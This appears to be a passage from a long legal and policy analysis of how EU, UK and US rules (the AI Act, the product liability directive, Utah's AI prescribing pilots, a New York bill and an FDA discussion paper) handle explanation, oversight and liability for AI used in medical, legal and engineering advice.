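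Such comparisons can mislead when either of two facts would have been enough. If the customer had missed two payments and either one would have led to a refusal, removing them one at a time would change nothing, and the company might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. It would have to remove both at once. Ten facts that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations. Even so, these tests are better evidence of what the company "actually applied" than a language model's own account of its reasons, which often omits what influenced the answer.

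If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. These rules address secrecy but not the scale of the computation.

The GDPR right helps little with most professional advice because it covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as itself a decision when the lender relied heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors always follow their software. But that ruling concerned contracts, and a doctor who examines the patient and can reject the software's advice normally makes the decision.

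### Three duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks, the input data it needs and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A provider can therefore comply even if nobody can trace how the model arrived at a particular answer.

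Article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not protect them much. In the trial of physicians trained in AI, those offered flawed advice still did worse than the rest.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, if a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is easier than explaining how the model works. For example, a court could explain that the judge read a draft by the software, rejected its figure for damages and reached a different one for stated reasons. It would not have to explain how the model wrote the draft.

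The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, emergency triage and the administration of justice. Medical devices enter the high-risk category through a different annex. A patient whose doctor followed software's advice on a dose therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, although the software may have to meet the requirements of Articles 13 and 14.

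### Which professional tools are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply both tests. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but the Commission published this draft only on 19 May.

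Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the Annex III rules simply by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the requirements a high-risk system must meet in Europe, whereas in the US a doctor's review is part of what qualifies clinical software for an exemption.

Medical software is high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it. Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, while most in class I are not, according to a table from the Medical Device Coordination Group, an EU expert body (MDCG, 2025). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so the kidney doctor's product would probably be high-risk. A tool that a hospital builds for its own use under the device rules would not be high-risk. A general chatbot may also fall outside the category if its developer does not intend it for medical use,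 even though a doctor could ask it the same question.

A system that drafts judgments, or selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case, is high-risk if its provider intends it for judges, but keyword search generally is not. The European Commission excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers from the high-risk category because parties and lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. This distinction fits the concern that a judge's published reasons should be the real reasons for the decision, but it leaves tools like those that produced many false citations outside the high-risk rules.

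Engineers' design software mostly falls outside too. A program that sizes beams is not part of a regulated product such as a lift, and the product safety laws listed in the Act do not cover buildings. Annex III covers AI used in critical infrastructure, but only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). A system that only informs operators or makes a network more efficient would not qualify.

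| Tool | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product that recommends drug doses to doctors | Yes, in class IIa or above | A notified body must assess it |
| Hospital's tool for its own use | No | No notified body is involved |
| Lawyer's research assistant | No | The lawyer does not act for the court |
| Tool that applies the law to the facts for a judge | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Engineer's beam-sizing software | No | Neither route covers it |
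| AI that prevents physical damage to a water network | Yes | It protects critical infrastructure |

An expert's role can also matter more than their profession. The Commission suggests that a court-appointed engineer reporting on a collapsed floor may be acting on the court's behalf, so a system intended for that work could be high-risk. The rule would not cover an engineer hired by one of the parties, even if the software were identical.

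General-purpose products are harder to classify because their providers advertise them for many uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider clearly excludes them in all the relevant documents. Excluding those purposes in the terms of service may not be enough if the advertising mentions legal research or public decision-making.

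Some duties also apply to tools outside the high-risk category. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether the system is a law firm's research tool or a hospital's diagnostic software. They do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a set of amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

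| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as tools for judges | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The exemption is difficult to apply to software built on a foundation model. If the supplier replaces the model, a medical product's advice may change a great deal even though its screens and instructions stay the same. A regulator would have to decide whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, and the developer would have a reason to describe it as routine maintenance.

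The Omnibus does not list Article 86 among the provisions it delays, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026. But the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the whole Act to older high-risk systems only if they change significantly after the new dates. On that reading, a person could not normally invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

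The rules for medical products may also become narrower. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law offers equivalent protection, and it can then limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. A further proposal would have moved all regulated products into a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply directly. The final law moved only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

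### An injured patient's claim

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. Older products stay under the old rules, so courts may have to decide whether a heavily updated chatbot from 2025 counts as a new product.

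Suppose the kidney doctor's product recommends the full dose of an antibiotic that can damage hearing, although the drug's label calls for half that dose in patients with failing kidneys. The doctor prescribes the full dose, and the patient loses much of her hearing. To win compensation from the product's manufacturer, she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

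Her injury counts as damage. She can sue the firm that sold the product and, if a fault in the foundation model made the product defective, the company that built the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The seller might argue that information, rather than a product, harmed her. Under the old law, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not defective although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. The seller's argument is weaker than the newspaper's because software that calculates a dose for one patient differs from a printed column, and the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The argument could still succeed for a product that does little more than display a guideline.

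If the patient shows that her claim is plausible, for instance with her medical record, the advice and the drug label, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. She could ask for test results on patients with kidney disease, complaints about wrong doses, and records of which model version answered her doctor. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is more useful to her than access to the model's weights.

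The directive helps her further by telling courts to presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
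| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

Suppose the company cooperates and no safety breach emerges. A fluent recommendation of the wrong dose may not look like an obvious malfunction, so the patient relies on the last row of the table. An expert testifies that nobody can trace how the model chose the dose. This supports her claim that proof is excessively difficult, but she must also show that a defect is likely. Her expert puts the same question to the same version 40 times, and it recommends the full dose 26 times. Together with the label, this is strong evidence that the product is unsafe for patients like her. The court could then presume the defect without any explanation of the model.

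Causation is more complicated because a doctor stood between the software and the patient. The company could argue that the doctor would have prescribed the full dose anyway. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows why this argument may be hard to answer with statistics. Clinicians were wrong in 27.0% of cases without AI and 38.3% with the biased model. If the model never prevented an error, the share of errors that it caused is

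(38.3 − 27.0) ÷ 38.3 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. A court that took "likely" to mean more than 50% would not find a causal link on this figure alone. The patient would do better with evidence about her own doctor, such as a note that planned half the dose before the software recommended more. She might also rely on the fourth row, since an overdose is the typical result of advice to give too much. The company could then use statistics like these to try to rebut the presumption.

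Under the directive, a third party's mistake, such as a doctor's failure to read the label, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The court still considers the instructions when it decides how safe people are entitled to expect the product to be. But it must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the experiments on automation bias make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a doctor accepting the dose.

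A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict or exclude this defence. A model's opacity should not be enough to establish the defence, because a developer could have discovered the wrong dose by testing the product on cases of patients with failing kidneys. The defence is more plausible for an error that appears only with an unusual combination of drugs and phrasing.

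The company cannot avoid liability by showing that the product was safe at launch if a later software update under its control caused the defect. It also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit the patient's right to compensation.

### A client who loses only money

Suppose a legal research product wrongly tells a lawyer that his client can leave her lease early. The client moves out, and a court orders her to pay €20,000 in rent. Even if she can prove that the product was defective, the directive probably gives her no claim against its maker, because she has lost only money. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

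The directive does allow compensation for financial losses that result from those kinds of damage, so the patient who lost her hearing could claim lost earnings. If the tenant developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of the advice, she might claim for treatment and time off work, but she still could not claim the original rent, because the illness did not cause that loss.

The same limit applies in engineering. If software specifies a beam that is too small, and the beam collapses and injures someone, the directive covers the injury. It also covers damage to a home, but not to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the owner discovers the weakness in time and pays to strengthen the floor, the expense is probably a purely financial loss, so the owner may be unable to recover it from the software's maker under these rules.

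The tenant can still sue her lawyer, and perhaps the software company, for breach of contract or negligence under national law, but the directive's presumptions do not apply to those claims. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law that would have made some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The lawyer and the lawyer's insurer are likely to pay for bad advice, and the company that designed the product may never have to explain its test results to a court.

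### Firms without the evidence

The organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the technical evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot describe decisions that pass through a chain of models, databases and software services, often controlled by different companies. A firm may record what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not the model version, the full prompt or the documents the system retrieved. It may then be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed answer.

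This objection to a duty that falls on a hospital or bank alone is fair, and the AI Act partly addresses it. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing. But the original provider can avoid this second duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer of a general chatbot could use such a statement to refuse to help a medical firm.

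A company could also lawfully delete its record of the kidney advice long before the patient suspects the advice was faulty. The AI Act normally requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. An injured person can sue up to ten years after the product reached the market, but must do so within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

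The product liability directive penalises a company for withholding evidence it has, but not expressly for failing to collect any. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to record less, but they also have a reason to record more, because they need evidence to rebut a court's presumption that a product is defective. A hospital can protect itself by requiring suppliers to keep the prompt, retrieved documents, settings and model version for as long as patients can bring claims. These records would let an expert run the same question again, though they would not explain the model.

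Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office has exclusive powers over many products whose developer also built the underlying model, but national authorities supervise medical devices and tools for the administration of justice.

### Whether presumptions deter useful products

A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries its product causes, and courts do not reduce that amount to reflect the injuries the product prevents. Developers could therefore withhold a product that would make patients safer overall. Presumptions increase this risk because courts will sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause.

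Suppose a medical product handles a million consultations a year, prevents 100 serious injuries and causes 10, and each injury costs €200,000. Compensation for the 10 injuries comes to €2 million, or €2 per consultation. If presumptions make the company pay for another 10 injuries that had other causes, the cost rises to €4 per consultation. Preventing the 100 injuries saves €20 million, or €20 per consultation, so hospitals should be willing to pay a price that covers the liability.

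These figures are invented, and the result would change for a product with smaller benefits or a developer that cannot charge its users. The directive covers commercial products that are free of charge, so the company behind a free chatbot would have to find another source of money to pay claims. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A small firm might also struggle to pay one large claim, even if its product were profitable on average, and would need insurance.

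The Council of the European Union (2024) takes the opposite view of the reform's effect. It predicts that the new rules will encourage the use of AI by giving businesses legal certainty and giving injured people the same protection whatever technology is involved. A hospital may be more willing to buy an opaque product if its maker shares the risk. No court has yet applied the new presumptions, so the prediction is untested. The requirement to show that a defect or causal link is likely should exclude the weakest claims, but much depends on how national judges interpret "likely".

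### Responsibility according to the UK committee

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the British legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and finds that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with "those who are best able" to prevent harm, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator.

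This approach contrasts with the High Court's in *Ayinde*, where Sharp placed the duty to check AI research on the lawyer. The two are compatible because a lawyer can look up a citation and keep a false one from reaching the court, whatever the developer has done. The committee was mainly concerned with people who have no such adviser, including prisoners profiled by AI systems and workers flagged by them for discipline.

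Under its principle, responsibility falls on different parties for different mistakes in professional advice. The developer of beam-sizing software is best able to prevent an error in a formula, since one correction protects every user. Only the engineer can ask the client whether an office will hold paper records. A wrong drug dose falls between the two, because the developer can test thousands of kidney cases before release and the doctor can check one patient's dose against the label. Placing all the responsibility on either side would weaken the other's reason to prevent the error.

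The EU directive is closer to the committee's position than to a rule that places all liability on the professional. An injured patient can recover full compensation from the manufacturer even if the doctor was also at fault. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital under national law, and its sales contract may already set their share. A hospital with little bargaining power could therefore still bear a large part of the cost, which is the outcome the committee objects to. A hospital that built the tool itself may count as the manufacturer, with no separate developer to share the cost.

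## Utah's prescribing pilots and oversight by sampling results

Most of the rules described so far assume that software advises and a professional decides. Utah is testing software that issues some prescriptions itself, with doctors checking a sample afterwards. The state relies on limits to what the software may prescribe and on counts of how often doctors agree with it, but does not require the models to explain their decisions.

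A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to set aside a state professional rule for one company for up to 12 months, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five clinical pilots. Three of them renew existing prescriptions, including the first, run by Doctronic. The other two assess patients and start treatment. One, from Nolla Health, has issued new prescriptions for acne since October 2026.

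### Renewals by Doctronic

Doctronic's chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the process. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a doctor.

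The original list had 192 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and contraceptives, but no controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

The service went live in January 2026. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. The report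 omits the number of renewals behind these findings, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

### Acne prescriptions by Nolla

Nolla's system uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to a fixed set of questions. It can select only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules exclude anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. A regulator can read and test these rules, which is an advantage over an open-ended chatbot. But the rule on severe acne depends on an accurate severity score, and if an opaque model derives that score from a photograph, the rule is only as reliable as the model.

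*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the pilot's three stages of oversight, shown here with those for Doctronic and for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs.

| Company | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, in the original plan | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
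| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Continuing |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |

Accounts of Nolla's second stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients with daily reviews. The state's FAQ mentions weekly reviews at that stage and a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions later. It also sets conditions for leaving the first stage: two physicians must approve each prescription, they must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the system must not have missed any case that its rules exclude. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with its system more than 96% of the time.

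### From decision-maker to auditor

In the first stage, the doctor decides and can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already have the medicine when the doctor finds a mistake. In the third, doctors audit a sample of prescriptions and never see most of them. These audits mainly protect future patients by revealing faults in the system.

None of the stages requires the model to explain its answers. Doctronic's agreement comes closest to requiring this, since reviewers in the first two stages assess the "clinical reasoning" and the company must log every decision point. But the first stage's benchmarks are the rates of approval, agreement with doctors and successful transmission to pharmacies. The log also contains only what the system recorded, which may omit what influenced its answer.

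A licensed physician's name still appears on every prescription, but under Doctronic's agreement the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for these professionals as unchanged. An engineer who sealed work in this way could lose their licence. Patients keep their right to sue, and under the FAQ, companies must insure themselves against harm from AI or set aside their own funds for it.

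### What a clean record proves

Suppose that doctors review n prescriptions and find no serious errors. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly p = 3 ÷ n. After 100 clean cases, the upper bound is about 3%, so the system could still be making a serious error for one patient in 33. After 500, it is about 0.6%, or one in 167. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that.

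The bound also applies only to the mix of cases that doctors reviewed. Under Doctronic's original plan, the system could leave the first stage after 250 cases in total. That averages little more than one case for each of the 192 drugs, and a few common drugs would probably account for most of the cases. The state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group. A clean record would then give an upper bound of 1.2% for each group, a considerable improvement, although problems with a rarely used drug could still go unnoticed.

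The record may also come from an older version of the system, because Doctronic proposes using clinical outcomes to train its AI further. A cautious regulator would send a changed model back to an earlier stage.

### How often a sample finds an error

Once doctors check only a sample, the chance that a random sample of m prescriptions contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one error. Over ten weeks, the samples together have about an 87% chance.

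The delay matters most for a popular service. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, an error rate of 1% means 10 wrong prescriptions a week. With weekly samples of 20, the first error would turn up after five or six weeks on average, by which time about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Checking 10% of prescriptions would find errors sooner because the sample would grow with the service. Each wrong prescription would have a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so the chance of finding at least one of the 10 in a given week would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Most of the others would remain undiscovered unless the company then went back through its records.

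These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. Doctors often accept wrong advice from software, and a reviewer who sees the AI's decision before forming an opinion may do the same. If reviewers catch only a share s of errors, they observe an error rate of p × s, and every figure gets worse.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 100 clean cases | Upper bound after 500 clean cases | Chance of finding an error in 20 cases | Chance of finding an error in 200 cases |
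|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 18% | 87% |
| 70% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 13% | 75% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 10% | 63% |

The last two columns again assume that 1% of decisions are wrong. If a second physician also reviews each case, each catches 70% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because both see the same file and the same recommendation. Utah could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors among the cases, or make their mistakes less related by asking them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

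Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. Doctors disagree with each other about acne, so some disagreements within the 5% that Utah tolerates will be matters of taste, but others could be dangerous. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, but even 99% allows 10 disagreements in 1,000 cases. A regulator needs someone other than the company to rate how serious those disagreements are. The office plans to have outside bodies review decision logs, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on their introduction in October.

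### Harms that a review of the file misses

Some errors are too rare for samples of this size to catch reliably. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 prescriptions, there is only about a 10% chance that the first 500 will include one. Doctors would need to review about 15,000 prescriptions without finding such a mistake to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than one in 5,000.

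Other errors do not show up in the file. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. If the patient wrongly reports that the drug is working, the AI may renew it. The reviewing doctor relies on the same answers and may agree, in which case the renewal counts as a success. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should be required to have access to patients' existing health records. It compares the benefits of access with the information that clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is fair because many doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient.

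Delayed harm is even harder to detect. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot excludes drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring, but the published list includes spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the kidneys fail. Doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients who take it. A patient whose kidneys were slowly getting worse might feel well and give reassuring answers at every renewal. Long-term use of clindamycin alone for acne can encourage resistant bacteria, which a reviewer reading the file the next day would not see.

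Finding such harms requires following patients for months and comparing them with similar patients whose doctors made the decisions. This would be a form of post-market monitoring, or checking how a product performs after its release. Utah requires companies to report complaints and known adverse outcomes, but a patient who goes to hospital may not connect the illness with a prescription renewal or tell the company.

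### The medical board's objections and the case for access

The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

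The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answers the board's concern only for the first stage, and the concern applies mainly to the later ones. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board has since set up a working group that meets with the AI office to discuss proposals, so doctors now have more influence over new pilots than they had over the first.

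According to TechRepublic, a March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited evidence from before its launch and unresolved questions about accountability. The analysis called for independent evaluation and public reporting of performance.

Supporters reply that without the AI, prescriptions would often go unrenewed. Doctronic's proposal cites a newspaper report that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area. A person who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may miss doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. Supporters would weigh the AI's errors against the harm patients suffer while they wait, because a system that makes some errors could still leave patients healthier.

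The argument is sound in principle, but Utah does not yet have the figures to test it. The gain also depends on patients' other options. Doctronic itself offers video visits with a doctor for $39, so for some patients the AI saves money and time but does not provide care they would otherwise lack. The case for access is weaker for acne than for blood pressure because few people are seriously harmed by waiting for a cream, though a wrong cream is also less dangerous than a wrong heart drug.

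Federal law adds further uncertainty because Utah can waive only its own rules. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the Cures Act exemption. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in *ASCO AI in Oncology* whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

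### New York's proposed ban

New York legislators have proposed nearly the opposite. Senate Bill S7263 would prohibit a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot would be liable, but a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to others would not. Users could sue for their actual losses, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The operator would have to tell users they were dealing with an AI, but that notice would not protect it from a claim.

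These details come from the version that lawyers analysed in March 2026. A Senate committee had approved the bill by six votes to none, according to StateScoop, but the legislature has not passed it. An amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A*, went to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. If it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

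Like Utah's pilots, the bill does not address how a model works. A court would look at what the chatbot told the user and decide whether only a licensed person may give such advice, which can be difficult. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) criticises the bill as vague and argues that it reaches far beyond chatbots that pose as professionals. For example, a chatbot could probably explain what a lease is, but telling a tenant whether a clause in her own lease is enforceable might be legal advice.

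An operator that cannot predict every answer its model will give would have good reason to block whole subjects. This would prevent some harmful advice, such as a wrong dose that the patient has no way to check. It would also deny correct answers to people who can't afford a professional, and the operator would not be liable if going without advice harmed them. The bill's sponsors are more worried about users who mistake a chatbot for a human professional. The notice requirement addresses that worry directly and does much less harm, although a person who knows the adviser is an AI may still follow bad advice.

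Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills that would license AI medical services, ABC News reports. To issue a licence, a state would have to decide what evidence it needs before software treats anyone, whereas Utah gathers much of its evidence during treatment. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks the software should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they may practise.

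## The US proposal to test medical AI as doctors are tested

Utah collects evidence about AI prescribing one pilot at a time. The FDA is considering a national approach, in which generative AI medical products would go through something like the exams and supervised practice that doctors complete, with further checks after release. It described the idea in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions for the public and sets no policy.

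The FDA normally tests medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's doubt that this is practical when users can type anything. A patient described by ten facts, each with four possible values, gives more than a million combinations, and the doctor can word the question in many ways. Medical examiners also cannot test a student on every patient the student will treat. They test a sample of knowledge and skills, and other doctors supervise the graduate's early work.

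The FDA's main difficulty with generative models is that their answers vary between runs, which makes them harder to test than older AI models. Their lack of explainability is a lesser problem. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the FDA's advisers, described older models as generally reproducible "even if not fully explainable", and the agency has authorised many of them.

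The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative one, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports one exception in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, obtained clearance in December 2025 for a product with a language model. The spokesperson and Innolitics may define a generative device differently, because UpDoc's model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath.

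### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts. From lowest to highest, the software gives information without pointing to any action, directs the user towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Developers would have to provide more evidence for functions that score high on both. Innolitics describes several of the FDA's examples, including these three.

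| Function | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs an action | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Acts alone | More limited |
| Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

The chest pain function only supplies information, but a patient who stays at home with a heart attack may die. By contrast, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk.

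Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to the standard method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The average harm from one use of a product is roughly

e × (1 − c) × h

where e is the chance of a wrong output, c is the chance that somebody catches it in time, and h is the harm if nobody does. The severity axis corresponds to h, and the independence axis is a rough guide to c. Testing has to supply e. Suppose a product gives dangerous advice in 2% of cases. If a supervising doctor catches 65% of it, 0.7% reaches patients, but if the product acts alone, all 2% does.

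The formula also shows a weakness in the grid. A developer could lower a product's position by adding a supervising doctor, even if that doctor approves almost everything. The experiments on automation bias suggest that c varies widely with the format of the advice and the doctor's experience, so a regulator should want it measured.

The FDA would judge a function by what it does, so a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and drift into telling the patient what to do, so the agency would assess realistic conversations as well as single answers. Sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a failure.

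Functions for patients might score higher than those for professionals because patients are less able to recognise a wrong output. The FDA asks whether the same applies to generalists using a tool in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this is similar to the exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review.

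Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain which generative functions are medical devices, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. Device status matters for the kidney doctor's product because, if it qualifies for the exemption, the grid will not apply to it, however severe the harm from a wrong dose.

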